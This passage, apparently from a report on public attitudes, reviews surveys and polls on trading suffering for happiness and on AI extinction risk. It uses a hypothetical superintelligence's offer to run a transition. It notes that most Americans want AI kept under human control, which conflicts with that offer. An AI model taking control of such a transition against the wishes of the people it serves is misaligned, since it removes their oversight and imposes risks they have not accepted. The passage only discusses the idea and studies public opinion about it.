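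The survey also suggests that most people have little experience to draw on when they imagine something like Tomasik's genie. Of the 160 people who said that burns had caused them significant suffering, none chose burns as one of the worst things they had been through. Their burns were presumably minor compared with a minute in burning petrol.

### Surveys of the general public

Health economists have put milder questions to much larger and more representative samples. In many countries, they have asked people to value the worst health state on the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire. That state combines extreme pain, extreme anxiety or depression, and almost complete disability. On a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, its average value was about −0.03 in Japan, −0.57 in the United States and −0.97 in Ireland. Even in Ireland, one healthy year would roughly make up for a year in that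 state.

These numbers look far more favourable to the superintelligence than the answers about burning. But the usual time trade-off stops at −1, so very high exchange rates don't show up. The variation between countries suggests that a global vote on the offer might split along national lines, but differences in how the surveys were run could account for some of the variation.

Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, surveyed 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries about poverty. The average and median answers both implied that people would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one extra year of life. If the extra year is a comfortable one, a year in poverty is worth at most half as much to them as a comfortable year. The answers don't show whether they would still prefer a year in poverty to no year at all. It is a pity that nobody has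 surveyed this many people about agony, since it could be done.

### Polls about the risks of AI

Pollsters have recently asked Americans many questions about dangerous AI, though the answers don't necessarily show how people would judge this trade. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports on a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults that September. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 percent were almost certain that it could. Of all those polled, 48 percent wanted to pause development outright.

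| 2024 vote | Pause development | Continue because of the possible benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 58% | 28% |
| Trump | 44% | 40% |

This comes closest to a trade-off, because the second answer mentions benefits, but it still doesn't show what risk anyone would accept. Suppose two people would both tolerate a 5 percent chance of extinction in return for the benefits. If one thinks the chance is 1 percent and the other thinks it is 30 percent, the first will want to continue and the second to pause, even though they would accept the same risk. People might also vote for a pause because they expect to get the same benefits later and more safely.

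Other polls from the same autumn have the same limitation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 also want AI kept under human control, which conflicts with letting an AI run a transition. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, two-thirds of adults thought such AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards.

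The wording matters here too. Nearly half of Politico's respondents wanted a pause, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who choose "pause" might choose "slow down" if that were an option.

One website asks visitors to vote on whether to build a superintelligence with a 90 percent chance of producing a utopia, in which people can live as long as they like, and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Visitors choose whether to take part, so the votes can't represent the public, and the bad outcome is death rather than suffering. The limits on acceptable risk calculated by Growiec and Prettner and by Bostrom don't measure public opinion either, since they follow from assumptions about what people value.

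Researchers have also studied extinction risk using a game in which players can earn more by taking a small risk of ending the game. If the game ends this way, players keep their earnings in one version and lose everything in another. Players understood the difference and behaved roughly as they should have. This is encouraging for surveys about risk, though losing some winnings is far less serious than extinction.

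It is also unclear how much a bigger utopia would impress people. *The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Most wanted to prevent human extinction, but they did not think it would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity but allowed the survivors to recover. They seem to give little weight to the later generations who would never live. An AI might therefore gain little extra support by offering to add 10²⁵ happy minds, even though participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments agreed that adding one happy person makes a world better.

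### How the answers compare

The table converts the answers to the main questions into exchange rates, for comparison with the base case's break-even rate of 1,000.

| What people had to judge | Who answered | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a world with happy and tortured people is better than nothing | 474 people on Mechanical Turk | about 3 |
| The same kind of world, with the answer as a multiple | A pilot sample | 8.5 (median) |
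| Pressing a button to create a world with some suffering | 172 people in a pilot | 100 (median) |
| Pressing a button that hurts one stranger and pleases another | 14 people in a pilot | 800 or more |
| Burning for a minute to gain happy years | About 100 people on Mechanical Turk | "No amount" for almost half |
| Drowning in lava for a day to gain happy days | A Facebook group | "No amount" was the most common answer |

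The rates rise as the questions come closer to the offer. People give single digits when they judge an imaginary world from outside, hundreds when they would have to cause the suffering, and hundreds of thousands or an outright refusal when they would have to feel it. The kind of suffering also differs between the questions, so we can't say how much of the increase comes from each change. But the intensity of the suffering can't explain all of it, because the people who gave a rate of 3 were also thinking about torture.

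The evidence that online ethics communities are unusually afraid of suffering is weak. Almost half of an ordinary Mechanical Turk sample refused to burn for one minute, while the Facebook group was asked about a whole day. Members of online ethics communities have also named rates as low as 3, and only about 29 percent of Alexander's readers insisted on a guaranteed place in Heaven. Ordinary samples and these communities have never answered the same question, so nobody knows which would be more willing to accept the offer.

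Women ask for somewhat more happiness than men do. In the first of the experiments about imaginary worlds, women averaged 78 percent and men 72 percent. Women's average was also higher in the two later experiments, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Tomasik also found that women were more averse to the burning.

A person's answer to one question about trading suffering for happiness is a poor guide to their answer to another. Caviola's team asked participants whether they would relive the worst day of their life to relive the best one. Those who were less willing did ask for more happiness in the imaginary world, but the correlation was only 0.11. Many people may not have a single exchange rate between suffering and happiness, and may work one out only when asked.
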